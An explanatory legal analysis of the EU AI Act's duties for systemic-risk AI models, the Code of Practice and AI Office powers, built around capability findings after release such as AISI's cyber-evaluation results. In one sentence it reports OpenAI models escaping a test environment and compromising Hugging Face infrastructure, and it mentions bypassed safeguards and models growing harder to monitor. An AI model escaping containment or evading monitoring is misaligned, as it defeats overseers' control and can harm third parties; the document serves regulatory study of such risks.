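# Dangerous capabilities found after an AI model's release: the EU's systemic-risk duties and the AI Office's powers

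## The EU rules for the most capable AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024, it entered into force that August, and its parts have begun to apply in stages since. It covers companies that put AI products on the EU market wherever they are based, so an American or Chinese developer that sells access to a model in Poland has the same duties as a French one.

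Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and how strict the rules are depends on what a product is for. The Act imposes heavy duties on software that ranks job applicants, for example, and none on most ordinary software. Chapter V instead covers AI models, the trained components inside these products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its published answers to questions about the Act that a model is an essential part of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The same model can be part of a chatbot, a coding assistant and a customer service line, and the firms that built the last two may know little about how it was made. That is a large part of the case for putting duties on the model's developer as well as on the people who build with it.

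### General-purpose models and systemic-risk models

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Large language models are the standard example. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

"A wide range of tasks" is hard to measure, so the European Commission has published guidelines with a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the number of these steps in training is the model's training compute. The Commission notes that 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable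 numbers that training sets) and a large dataset. A model above this threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The provider is responsible for a model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time, which the Commission interprets broadly to include offering it as a download or through a cloud service or an app.

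Extra duties apply to a smaller group of models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. Systemic risk is, roughly, large-scale danger that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's figure for general-purpose models. A computing cluster performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

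The compute test is appealing because a developer can apply it early. The developer knows how much computing it has bought and planned well before anyone can say what the finished model can do. Article 52 relies on this by requiring the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen while training is still under way.

Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when such advances make it necessary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a summary page for providers, describes the threshold as under review. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic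 risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

### The duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties under Article 53. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must keep technical documentation up to date, including the model's evaluation results, and give it to the regulator on request. The provider must also give information to the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

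Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

- (a) They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- (b) They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
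- (c) They must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information about them and about possible corrective measures to the regulator without undue delay.
- (d) They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Only point (c) expressly requires reporting, and it applies to a "serious incident", which the Act defines by harm that has already happened, such as a death. Points (a) and (b) are based on risk, so they can apply when nobody has been hurt, but neither mentions telling the regulator. This gap causes much of the difficulty with dangerous capabilities found after release.

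### Who enforces them, and since when

National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, its department for AI. A national authority can ask the Commission to use these powers when it needs help with its own tasks.

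Some articles of the AI Act name the Commission and others name the AI Office, which can confuse a first-time reader. The Commission requests information under Article 91 and measures under Article 93, while the AI Office evaluates models under Article 92. Article 3(47) mostly resolves the confusion by treating every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Commission always holds the formal power and the AI Office carries out the work in practice.

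The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises the Commission, and the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model.

All the duties above are in Chapter V, which began to apply on 2 August 2025 under Article 113. The Commission's investigative and corrective powers in Articles 88 to 94 were not among the provisions that applied early, and the Act expressly excluded Article 101, on fines. The powers and the fines therefore began to apply on the general start date, 2 August 2026. For the twelve months in between, providers had binding obligations, but the Commission could not use any of its formal powers to enforce them.

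The European Commission said it would use the year before 2 August 2026 to cooperate with providers. If a provider had signed the Code of Practice but not yet put all of it into effect, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith. The Commission promised to enforce every obligation in full from 2 August 2026, with fines where necessary. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

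### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests to run, how often, or what result should stop a release. The Act leaves that detail to codes of practice and, eventually, to technical standards. Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting the codes drawn up. The Office can invite model providers and national authorities to take part, with support from industry, academia and civil society. The codes should cover how providers assess and manage systemic risks and how they document that work.

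The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) came out of that process. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with comments from more than a thousand interested parties. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the experts finished in July, only weeks before the duties began. The delay mattered because Article 56(9) would have let the Commission write common rules if no code had been ready by 2 August. The Commission and the member states then confirmed the Code as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show the Commission by other means that it meets its obligations.

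The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains ten commitments, is only for providers of systemic-risk models. A company that signs the Code (a signatory) first writes a Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk across all its models. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It adopts safety mitigations, which limit what the model will do for its users, and security mitigations, which protect the model against theft. It sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The last three commitments cover who inside the company is responsible for what, the reporting of serious incidents, and record-keeping and publication.

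Those commitments also cover AI agents, which are software that acts on its surroundings, for example by calling other programs, as well as answering questions. The European Commission notes that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and that several parts of the Safety and Security chapter call for signatories to consider a model's autonomous abilities and its use in agents. An ability that nobody saw in a plain chat window may well appear once someone connects the model to tools.

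### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU has amended the AI Act once since adopting it, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that changed dozens of the Act's provisions to simplify them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act and dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026, three days after publication. The current text is the consolidated version of that date.

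Press reports of a "delayed" AI Act refer mainly to the rules for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the rules for providers of general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every insertion and deletion, shows that Articles 51 to 55 on classification and duties, Articles 88 to 94 on the Commission's powers and Article 101 on fines are the same as in 2024. The definitions of a general-purpose model, systemic risk and a serious incident are also unchanged, as are the start dates for all of these provisions.

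The changes affect this area only marginally. Article 64 now provides for the AI Office to have adequate resources for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the EU's budget negotiations. New Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office stronger tools, including on-site inspections. These tools apply to AI systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and do not add to the Office's powers over the models themselves.

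The amendment to Article 56(6) concerns the Code. The Omnibus removed the Commission's option to approve a code by a formal legal act that gave it general validity across the EU, leaving only an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although no procedure for approval remains. Recital 41 of the Omnibus (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) makes it reasonably clear that providers are meant to be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital's cross-reference to Article 54(2) looks like a slip, since that provision is about a provider's representative in the EU and Article 55(2) is surely meant.

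### A dangerous ability that comes to light late

Suppose a provider releases a systemic-risk model in March, after tests that found nothing alarming. In October, outside researchers connect it to ordinary security tools and find that it can write working attacks on software that hospitals use. Nobody has attacked a hospital with it. This can be called a capability finding, meaning new evidence, obtained after release, that a model can do something dangerous that earlier assessment missed or underrated, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

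A serious incident requires harm, so the provider will usually have nothing to report under Article 55(1)(c) when a dangerous capability is found. The rest of the Act raises three separate questions about the finding: whether the provider must act on it, whether the provider must tell the AI Office, and whether the AI Office can step in on its own initiative. A provider might have to fix a problem that it has no duty to disclose, and the AI Office might be free to investigate a problem it learned of from a newspaper.

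## Capability findings and the limits of incident reporting

A capability finding can come about in several ways, and the differences matter because they affect what the provider could have known before release.

An ability found after a model's release was often there all along. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out such abilities through better prompts, tools or extra training. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for systemic-risk models, gives its purpose as accurately measuring everything the model can likely do. If an unchanged model fails a hacking exercise in February with a clumsy prompt and passes it in September with a good one, the February score was too low.

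In other cases, a model becomes more capable because someone gives it new tools or more computing power. A model that can only produce text is less dangerous than the same model with a web browser, a command line and a program that lets it retry after a failure. A model may also do better with more inference compute, the computing power it uses when it runs rather than when it trains. The Code lists access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute among the ways a model's capabilities can change materially.

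Safeguards can also turn out to be breakable. A provider may know that its model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but sell it anyway because it has trained the model to refuse such requests and filters its answers. If someone then publishes a reliable way around the refusals and the filter, the provider will have estimated the model's knowledge correctly but underestimated how much of it an ordinary user could get.

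Sometimes the evidence is about another company's model. The Code defines a "similar model" as one that a signatory assumes, based on the public or private information it has, to be materially alike in its capabilities, its tendencies and what its surroundings allow it to do. If a rival's model of much the same design can write working malware, the provider has some evidence that its own model may be able to as well, even before testing it.

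Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a signatory to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation in the signatory's tests, later improvements in capability and the circumvention of safeguards. A capability found after release may fall within that margin, in which case the original decision to release the model can still stand.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish bringing out an ability a model already has from adding a new one. Agent software that lets a model plan, act and correct itself arguably does both. Under the Code, the distinction matters less than it seems, because the glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model. A provider therefore cannot easily rebut a finding by arguing that outsiders tested a different product.

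### One model, several scores

The setup can make a large difference to what the same model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this effect for hacking.

AISI tests models on hacking exercises and limits each attempt to a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Early in 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* then measured how much difference larger budgets make.

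AISI expresses a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model had a horizon of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, the limit AISI had used in earlier work, and around 4 hours with 50 million. For the most advanced models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A provider that tested the first model only at the lower limit could honestly report a horizon about six times too short.

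The smaller budget especially hides what models can do on the hardest tasks, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking exercises only once the budget reached 10 million tokens. The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks), would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

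The technical paper on this work gives a way to tell whether a test has found a model's limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used AISI's data on ten models, each with five attempts at 71 hacking exercises and up to 50 million tokens an attempt. They plotted the share of attempts that had succeeded by each point in the budget. They then compared the success rate *y* at the cap with the rate at half the cap, and turned the difference into a slope:

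$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}(2)}$$

McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and treated anything below one as a plateau. For example, a model that solved 60% of the exercises with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million would have a slope of about 10, so its curve would still be climbing. All ten models were above the threshold at the token cap, so their scores are lower bounds. The true limits could be a good deal higher, since the researchers deliberately used simple, general methods and did not tune the setup to each model.

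On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the two that levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, was probably too weak to get further, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, probably levelled off because it was already completing a high share of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model has little ability or that the test is too easy to show further improvement.

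Extra compute does not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues also raised the budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained about 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, they nearly doubled an already large budget and gained about 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks the gains are strongest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. In the hacking tests, the models were told whether each answer was correct, which helped them, although a real attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. On this evidence, hacking capabilities are more likely to be discovered late than capabilities in fields where a model gets little feedback. The HealthBench result offers little reassurance about biological weapons, which involve quite different skills from advising patients.

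AISI also found that newer models did better on average but did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. One model's results are therefore decent evidence of whether a similar model has a broad ability, such as finding flaws in software, but poor evidence of whether it can carry out a particular attack.

Developers can also underestimate a model's most dangerous capabilities even when they deliberately test for them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to train a downloadable model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The paper concludes that releasing the model added little risk, but warns that the attempt may not have reached the model's maximum ability, because the training sets were limited in size and variety and the agents had only basic browser and terminal tools.

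A pre-release test also becomes less informative with time. AISI points out that as the price per token falls, more people can afford large token budgets. An attack that was too expensive at release may become affordable within months, even if the model hasn't changed.

### The September finding

In a fictional example, a systemic-risk model goes on sale in the EU on 2 March 2026. Its provider's pre-release tests rated it incapable of carrying out complex cyberattacks in a test range. On 7 September the provider learns that outside researchers, using a new agent setup, have got the model to carry out such attacks in the range. Nobody is harmed.

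AISI's results make this scenario quite ordinary. The provider may have been careful and honest in March but stopped its tests at a budget that was normal at the time, or lacked agent software that appeared only in the summer. By September the Commission can use its formal powers, so it matters whether the provider must now file an incident report.

### The legal definition

Under paragraph 1(c) of the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a provider's reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities too. Point 49 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

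- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The researchers' work in the test range led to none of them.

The definition of "serious incident" fits models awkwardly because it covers malfunctions of an AI system, the finished product, while Article 55 puts the reporting duty on the provider of the model inside it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* partly closes the gap by having the provider report when the development or use of the model "causes" a serious incident. That verb sounds stricter than the definition's "directly or indirectly leads to". Even so, a provider probably couldn't rely on it to deny responsibility for a harm to which its model was only one contributor,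 because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot narrow it.

The recital's mention of development is more useful because it suggests that the duty also covers incidents before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider this incident reportable.

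The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, covers high-risk AI systems, and its fourth paragraph expressly excludes the duty on systemic-risk models. The Commission published a separate template for incident reports from providers of those models on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Code calls for details such as the dates of the incident, the resulting harm, the victims and the chain of events behind it. A provider using the template to report the September finding would have to leave much of it blank.

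### The Code's deadlines

Article 55 sets no reporting deadline beyond "without undue delay". Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, signatories accept fixed deadlines that run from the day they become aware that their model was involved in an incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
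| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The signatory must report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause, even without proof. Exceptional circumstances can excuse a late report. After the initial report, the signatory updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

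The five-day category might seem to cover the September finding, because it expressly includes cyberattacks. The category has no counterpart in Article 3(49), and the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. On a strict reading, then, a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the harms in the Act, most likely serious harm to property. On a looser reading, signatories have promised to report any serious breach, including the theft of a model's weights before the thief has used them. The looser reading seems to fit Measure 9.3 better, since the category would otherwise add little beyond a shorter deadline. Read that way, the category would also be the closest Commitment 9 comes to requiring signatories to report a danger before it causes harm.

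Neither reading covers the fictional model, because researchers who attack a practice network with its owner's permission have not breached anyone's security. The answer would be different if the model had got out of the practice network and into a real company's systems.

### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". It is debatable whether the September finding is one. Nothing that happened inside the range could have hurt anybody, which suggests that it is not. But the model had been on sale for six months, and anyone who found the same setup could have used it against a real hospital.

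Under the Code's incident reporting rules, a near miss does not require its own report. Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information that a signatory must report about a serious incident. The ninth is any pattern from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, and the measure gives data on near misses as the example. The initial report has to contain only the first seven, so the AI Office might first hear of a string of near misses in the final report, up to 60 days after the signatory has resolved the incident that followed them. If no incident follows, Commitment 9 never requires the signatory to report them. Near misses matter more elsewhere in the Code, for instance as a reason to update a Model Report.

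Commitment 9 applies to record-keeping earlier than to reporting. According to one of the chapter's recitals, information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider learns of the incident. Signatories therefore accept that they need processes for collecting it beforehand. A careful signatory would record the researchers' results in September, even though it does not have to report them as an incident.

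So no incident report is due on 7 September. The provider could still tell the AI Office voluntarily, though its lawyers might hesitate. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal says in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The assurance also covers only reports of serious incidents, and a capability finding is not a serious incident.

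The finding could still affect a later report. Suppose an attack in October does serious and irreversible damage to a hospital's network, and the traces resemble what the researchers got the model to do. Before September, the provider might reasonably have thought its model incapable of such an attack. Now that it has the researchers' results, it would find it much harder to deny having a reasonable suspicion. If it has signed the Code, it would have two days to report.

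## Systemic risk and the duty to keep assessing it

The provider in the September example has no serious incident to report, but the duties in Article 55(1)(a) and (b) do not depend on harm. Whether they cover a dangerous capability found after release depends on their wording and on two definitions in Article 3.

### What the provider must do

Point (a) requires the provider to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The EU AI Act names no protocols, so each provider decides, at least at first, which tests are good enough. The state of the art also changes. AISI's hacking results suggest that a token budget that matched best practice in March may fall well short of it by September. As part of the evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing. The testing must aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so a good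 score on a general knowledge benchmark is not enough. Point (a) does not specify when the provider must test.

Point (b) is broader. The provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Because the risks need only be "possible", the duty starts before anyone has established that a risk is real. "At Union level" excludes dangers that stay within one customer's product. Sources are whatever gives rise to a risk, and the Code's long list of them includes abilities such as hacking, tendencies such as resisting changes to the model's goals, access to tools, the number of users, and how easily an attacker can remove the safeguards. Under this list, a reliable way around a model's refusals is as relevant as a hidden ability.

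These risks can stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The Act requires providers to mitigate them but does not say how far providers must reduce them. Signatories to the Code, however, must reduce each systemic risk to a level that they can justify as acceptable.

### What makes a risk systemic

In the Act, a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Article 3(65) sets three further conditions for a systemic risk:

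- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. That can follow from the models' reach, or from negative effects on safety, public health or security, fundamental rights or society at large, whether those effects have happened or are "reasonably foreseeable".
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on the model to their users.

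Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The name "high-impact" is misleading, because the definition measures how advanced a capability is and ignores how much damage it could do. On the face of the text, a capability that could shut down a hospital is not high-impact if it falls short of what the most advanced models can do. In Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, Theodoros Karathanasis objects that using both "high-impact" and "significant impact" can cause confusion about where a risk comes from and how far its effects on the market extend.

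A risk must meet all of these conditions to count as systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient, so a frontier model can pose many dangers that are not systemic. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies the test to privacy risks, which count only if they arise from high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact at EU level and spread across the value chain. A customer service agent's leak of one company's client list would almost certainly not qualify.

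### Why a finding should reopen the assessment

The argument that Article 55 covers a capability finding has four steps:

1. Point (b) covers risks from a model's use. People mostly use a model after its release, so the duty must continue after release.
2. Recital 114 of the Act and the first recital of the Code's Safety and Security chapter both call for continuous assessment over the model's whole lifecycle.
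3. Systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a risk can be systemic before it has harmed anyone.
4. A capability finding changes what is reasonably foreseeable, so the provider must assess the risk again and, if necessary, reduce it.

The argument that the duty continues after release rests mainly on the word "use", which is in the binding text of Article 55. The provider must mitigate risks from use, and it can hardly mitigate a risk it first learns about six months after release unless the duty still applies. A provider could reply that it can assess the risks of future use before release, but that is true only of the risks it can see at the time. Article 55 also sets no end date for the duty.

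It is harder to find a continuing duty in point (a). Recital 114, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints beside the article on its page *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, links the necessary model evaluations "in particular" to the time before a model's first release. A provider could read this as describing a test that it only has to pass once. "In particular" does imply that other times matter too, and a standard that follows the state of the art is hard to reconcile with a single test, but the text does not require a new evaluation after a new finding. Point (b) is therefore a safer basis for the duty. In practice the result is much the same, because running new tests will often be the only sensible way to assess what the researchers have found.

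The next sentence of recital 114 says that providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", for example by monitoring the model after release and taking measures throughout its lifecycle. Recitals are not binding, and recital 114 could not by itself extend Article 55 to use after release. But the article already mentions use, and the recital explains what follows from that, as recitals normally do. *Regulating AI Agents* also treats the obligations as continuous, although it notes that model providers typically cannot see harms that depend on the setting in which a customer uses the model.

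The Code's first recital is more specific. In it, signatories recognise that they should regularly update their risk management "in response to improving and emerging model capabilities", which comes close to describing a capability finding. But only signatories have accepted that wording, and under the third recital they need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. If the provider had already assumed in March that its model might be able to attack a test range, and had put safeguards in place on that basis, the researchers' result might add very little.

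Foreseeability is hard to dispute here. The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a systemic risk does not require actual harm. Before 7 September, the provider in the example could say that serious cyberattacks by its model were not reasonably foreseeable, because its own tests had found the model incapable of them, although someone who knew about AISI's results might have doubted those tests. After 7 September it can no longer say so. It can still conclude that a real attack is unlikely, perhaps because a practice network lacks the defenders that a real company would have, but only by doing the assessment.

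The Commission's questions to companies suggest that it sees the duty in the same way. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how recent safety incidents had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which may not involve any incident. These questions do not commit the Commission to a legal position, but they would make little sense if a provider's assessment ended at release.

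### Risks "specific to" the most advanced capabilities

The argument's main weakness is the phrase "specific to". If a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a model that its competitors have overtaken may not pose one, however dangerous it is.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter took a similar view in a statement published when the Code came out in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the statement. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, because the definition of systemic risk centres on risks specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier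 of capabilities".

The chairs wrote the Code, not the Act, so their statement has no legal authority, though it is evidence of how informed readers understood the definition. Their main concern was that the rules would catch every company with a model above the 10^25 compute threshold, and they cited estimates that there would be hundreds of such models within a few years. That concern does not imply that a leading company can stop assessing last year's model when it releases a new one. The chairs also would not have needed to ask the Commission to clarify the text if it had been clear.

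The definition allows at least two readings. On the narrow reading, you compare the model with the best models available on the day of the finding, and a risk stops counting as systemic once the frontier has moved past that model. On the broad reading, "specific to" identifies a kind of risk. Autonomous hacking, for example, is a danger that came with the most advanced models, and it remains that kind of danger after the next generation arrives. Article 3(65) gives the broad reading some support because it refers to the capabilities of general-purpose AI models, not of the particular model under assessment.

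EU lawyers interpret a provision by its wording, context and purpose, and prefer readings that give it practical effect (*effet utile*). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of a different part of the Code, follows this approach. For "specific to", the wording leans towards the narrow reading, because "most advanced" is a comparison whose result changes over time. The purpose favours the broad reading, because a hospital is no safer from a hacking model when another company releases a better one. The context also favours the broad reading. According to the European Commission, a provider that disputes its model's classification remains bound by the extra obligations until the Commission informs it that it has accepted the argument. That rule would be strange if the obligations automatically lost their content whenever a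 rival released a stronger model.

The broad reading therefore seems better, but a provider could reasonably argue against it. Christoph Winter, who edits a scholarly commentary on these rules, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

Even on the narrow reading, the provider cannot ignore a finding. It must assess *possible* systemic risks, so it has to check whether the ability is still at the frontier. Article 3(64) refers to capabilities, not overall scores, so the provider has to compare models on that specific ability. AISI's results showed that an older model can still beat its successors on particular hacking tasks, so a model that is behind on average can still be among the best at something dangerous. The provider will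 usually be the first to make this comparison, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that even the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria, and that nobody compels them to disclose such judgements as decisions.

### Two hard examples

Suppose a model powers a chat app with 100 million users in the EU. Researchers find that, with the right prompt, it writes convincing scam messages based on a victim's social media posts. Dozens of smaller, cheaper models can do the same.

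Much of the definition fits, since the effects are foreseeable and the app reaches a large share of the population. Reach might even be enough for a "significant impact", because the definition lists it as an alternative to negative effects. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also allows the thresholds for identifying systemic-risk models to take account of how many users a model may affect. But if a small model creates the risk just as well, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, however many people use the app. The Code likewise treats specificity as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk and dependence on reach as only a "contributing" one.

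The provider would still have to check that the ability is common. If it is, Article 55 probably requires nothing further. That would change if the model could plan and run thousands of these scams from the first message to the bank transfer, because the danger would then come from autonomy that small models lack.

Suppose a provider released a model in October 2025 and has since released two better ones. In December 2026, researchers connect the old model to new agent software and find that it can break into the control systems of water utilities. Newer models are better at this, but their providers screen customers and block such requests. The old model is still on sale at a low price, with its weaker 2025 filters.

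This finding is outside Article 55 on the narrow reading and inside it on the broad one, even though the old model may be the easiest for an attacker to use. A provider that has signed the Code has much less room to argue, because cyber offence is one of the four "specified" systemic risks that signatories must identify in every full assessment. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The Code's drafters also considered models that others have overtaken. Commitment 6, on protecting a model against theft, does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. The commitments on assessing and reducing risk contain no such exemption.

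A signatory's lawyer might answer that the Code's ninth recital tells signatories, in cases of doubt, to interpret its list of risks in light of Article 3(65), which includes the words "specific to". But the same recital also tells them to read the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A provider that has not signed would have a better chance with the narrow reading. It could also point out that withdrawing the old model would achieve little if attackers can download a better one, which bears on how much risk the old model adds. If the old model was placed on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider would have until August 2027 to comply.

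The September model is an easier case. It is six months old, and attacking a test range is close to what the leading models can do. Unless the leading models have become much more capable since March, the provider has to reassess the risk under either reading.

### A duty to act is not a duty to tell

If the provider accepts all of this, repeats its tests with a larger token budget, confirms the researchers' result and tightens its filters, Article 55(1)(a) and (b) do not require it to tell the AI Office.

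Point (c) includes a reporting duty, but points (a) and (b) do not, which suggests the legislators left it out deliberately. Recital 115 likewise mentions reporting only for serious incidents.

Another possible argument for a duty to tell the Commission relies on Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission in the exercise of its powers. That most naturally means responding when the Commission uses a power. Reading it as a duty to volunteer information that nobody has requested would be a stretch.

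The other argument, from practical effect, is that the Commission cannot supervise a duty to reassess risks if it never hears about the findings that should trigger a reassessment. This argument has some force, but the Act already addresses the problem by giving the Commission powers to request information and evaluate models. A court would therefore probably not read a reporting duty into the provision.

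The AI Office therefore has to know what to ask. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, identifies one of the main obstacles to effective oversight as limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new biological risk findings, both before and after deployment. Signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to update their Model Reports and share them with the AI Office, which covers much of what Article 55 does not require.

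A provider that voluntarily informs the AI Office has some protection. Under Article 55(3), the Act's confidentiality rules apply to information that the authorities obtain under the article, including trade secrets. It is less certain whether those rules cover information that a provider volunteers outside its Article 55 duties.

### The legal force of the Code

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55(1) until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The obligations remain those of the Act, and companies that sign the Code still have to meet them (Kroet, 2025).

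A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code therefore does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance and would need to find another. The Commission has confirmed that the text of the Code is adequate, not that any particular signatory follows it.

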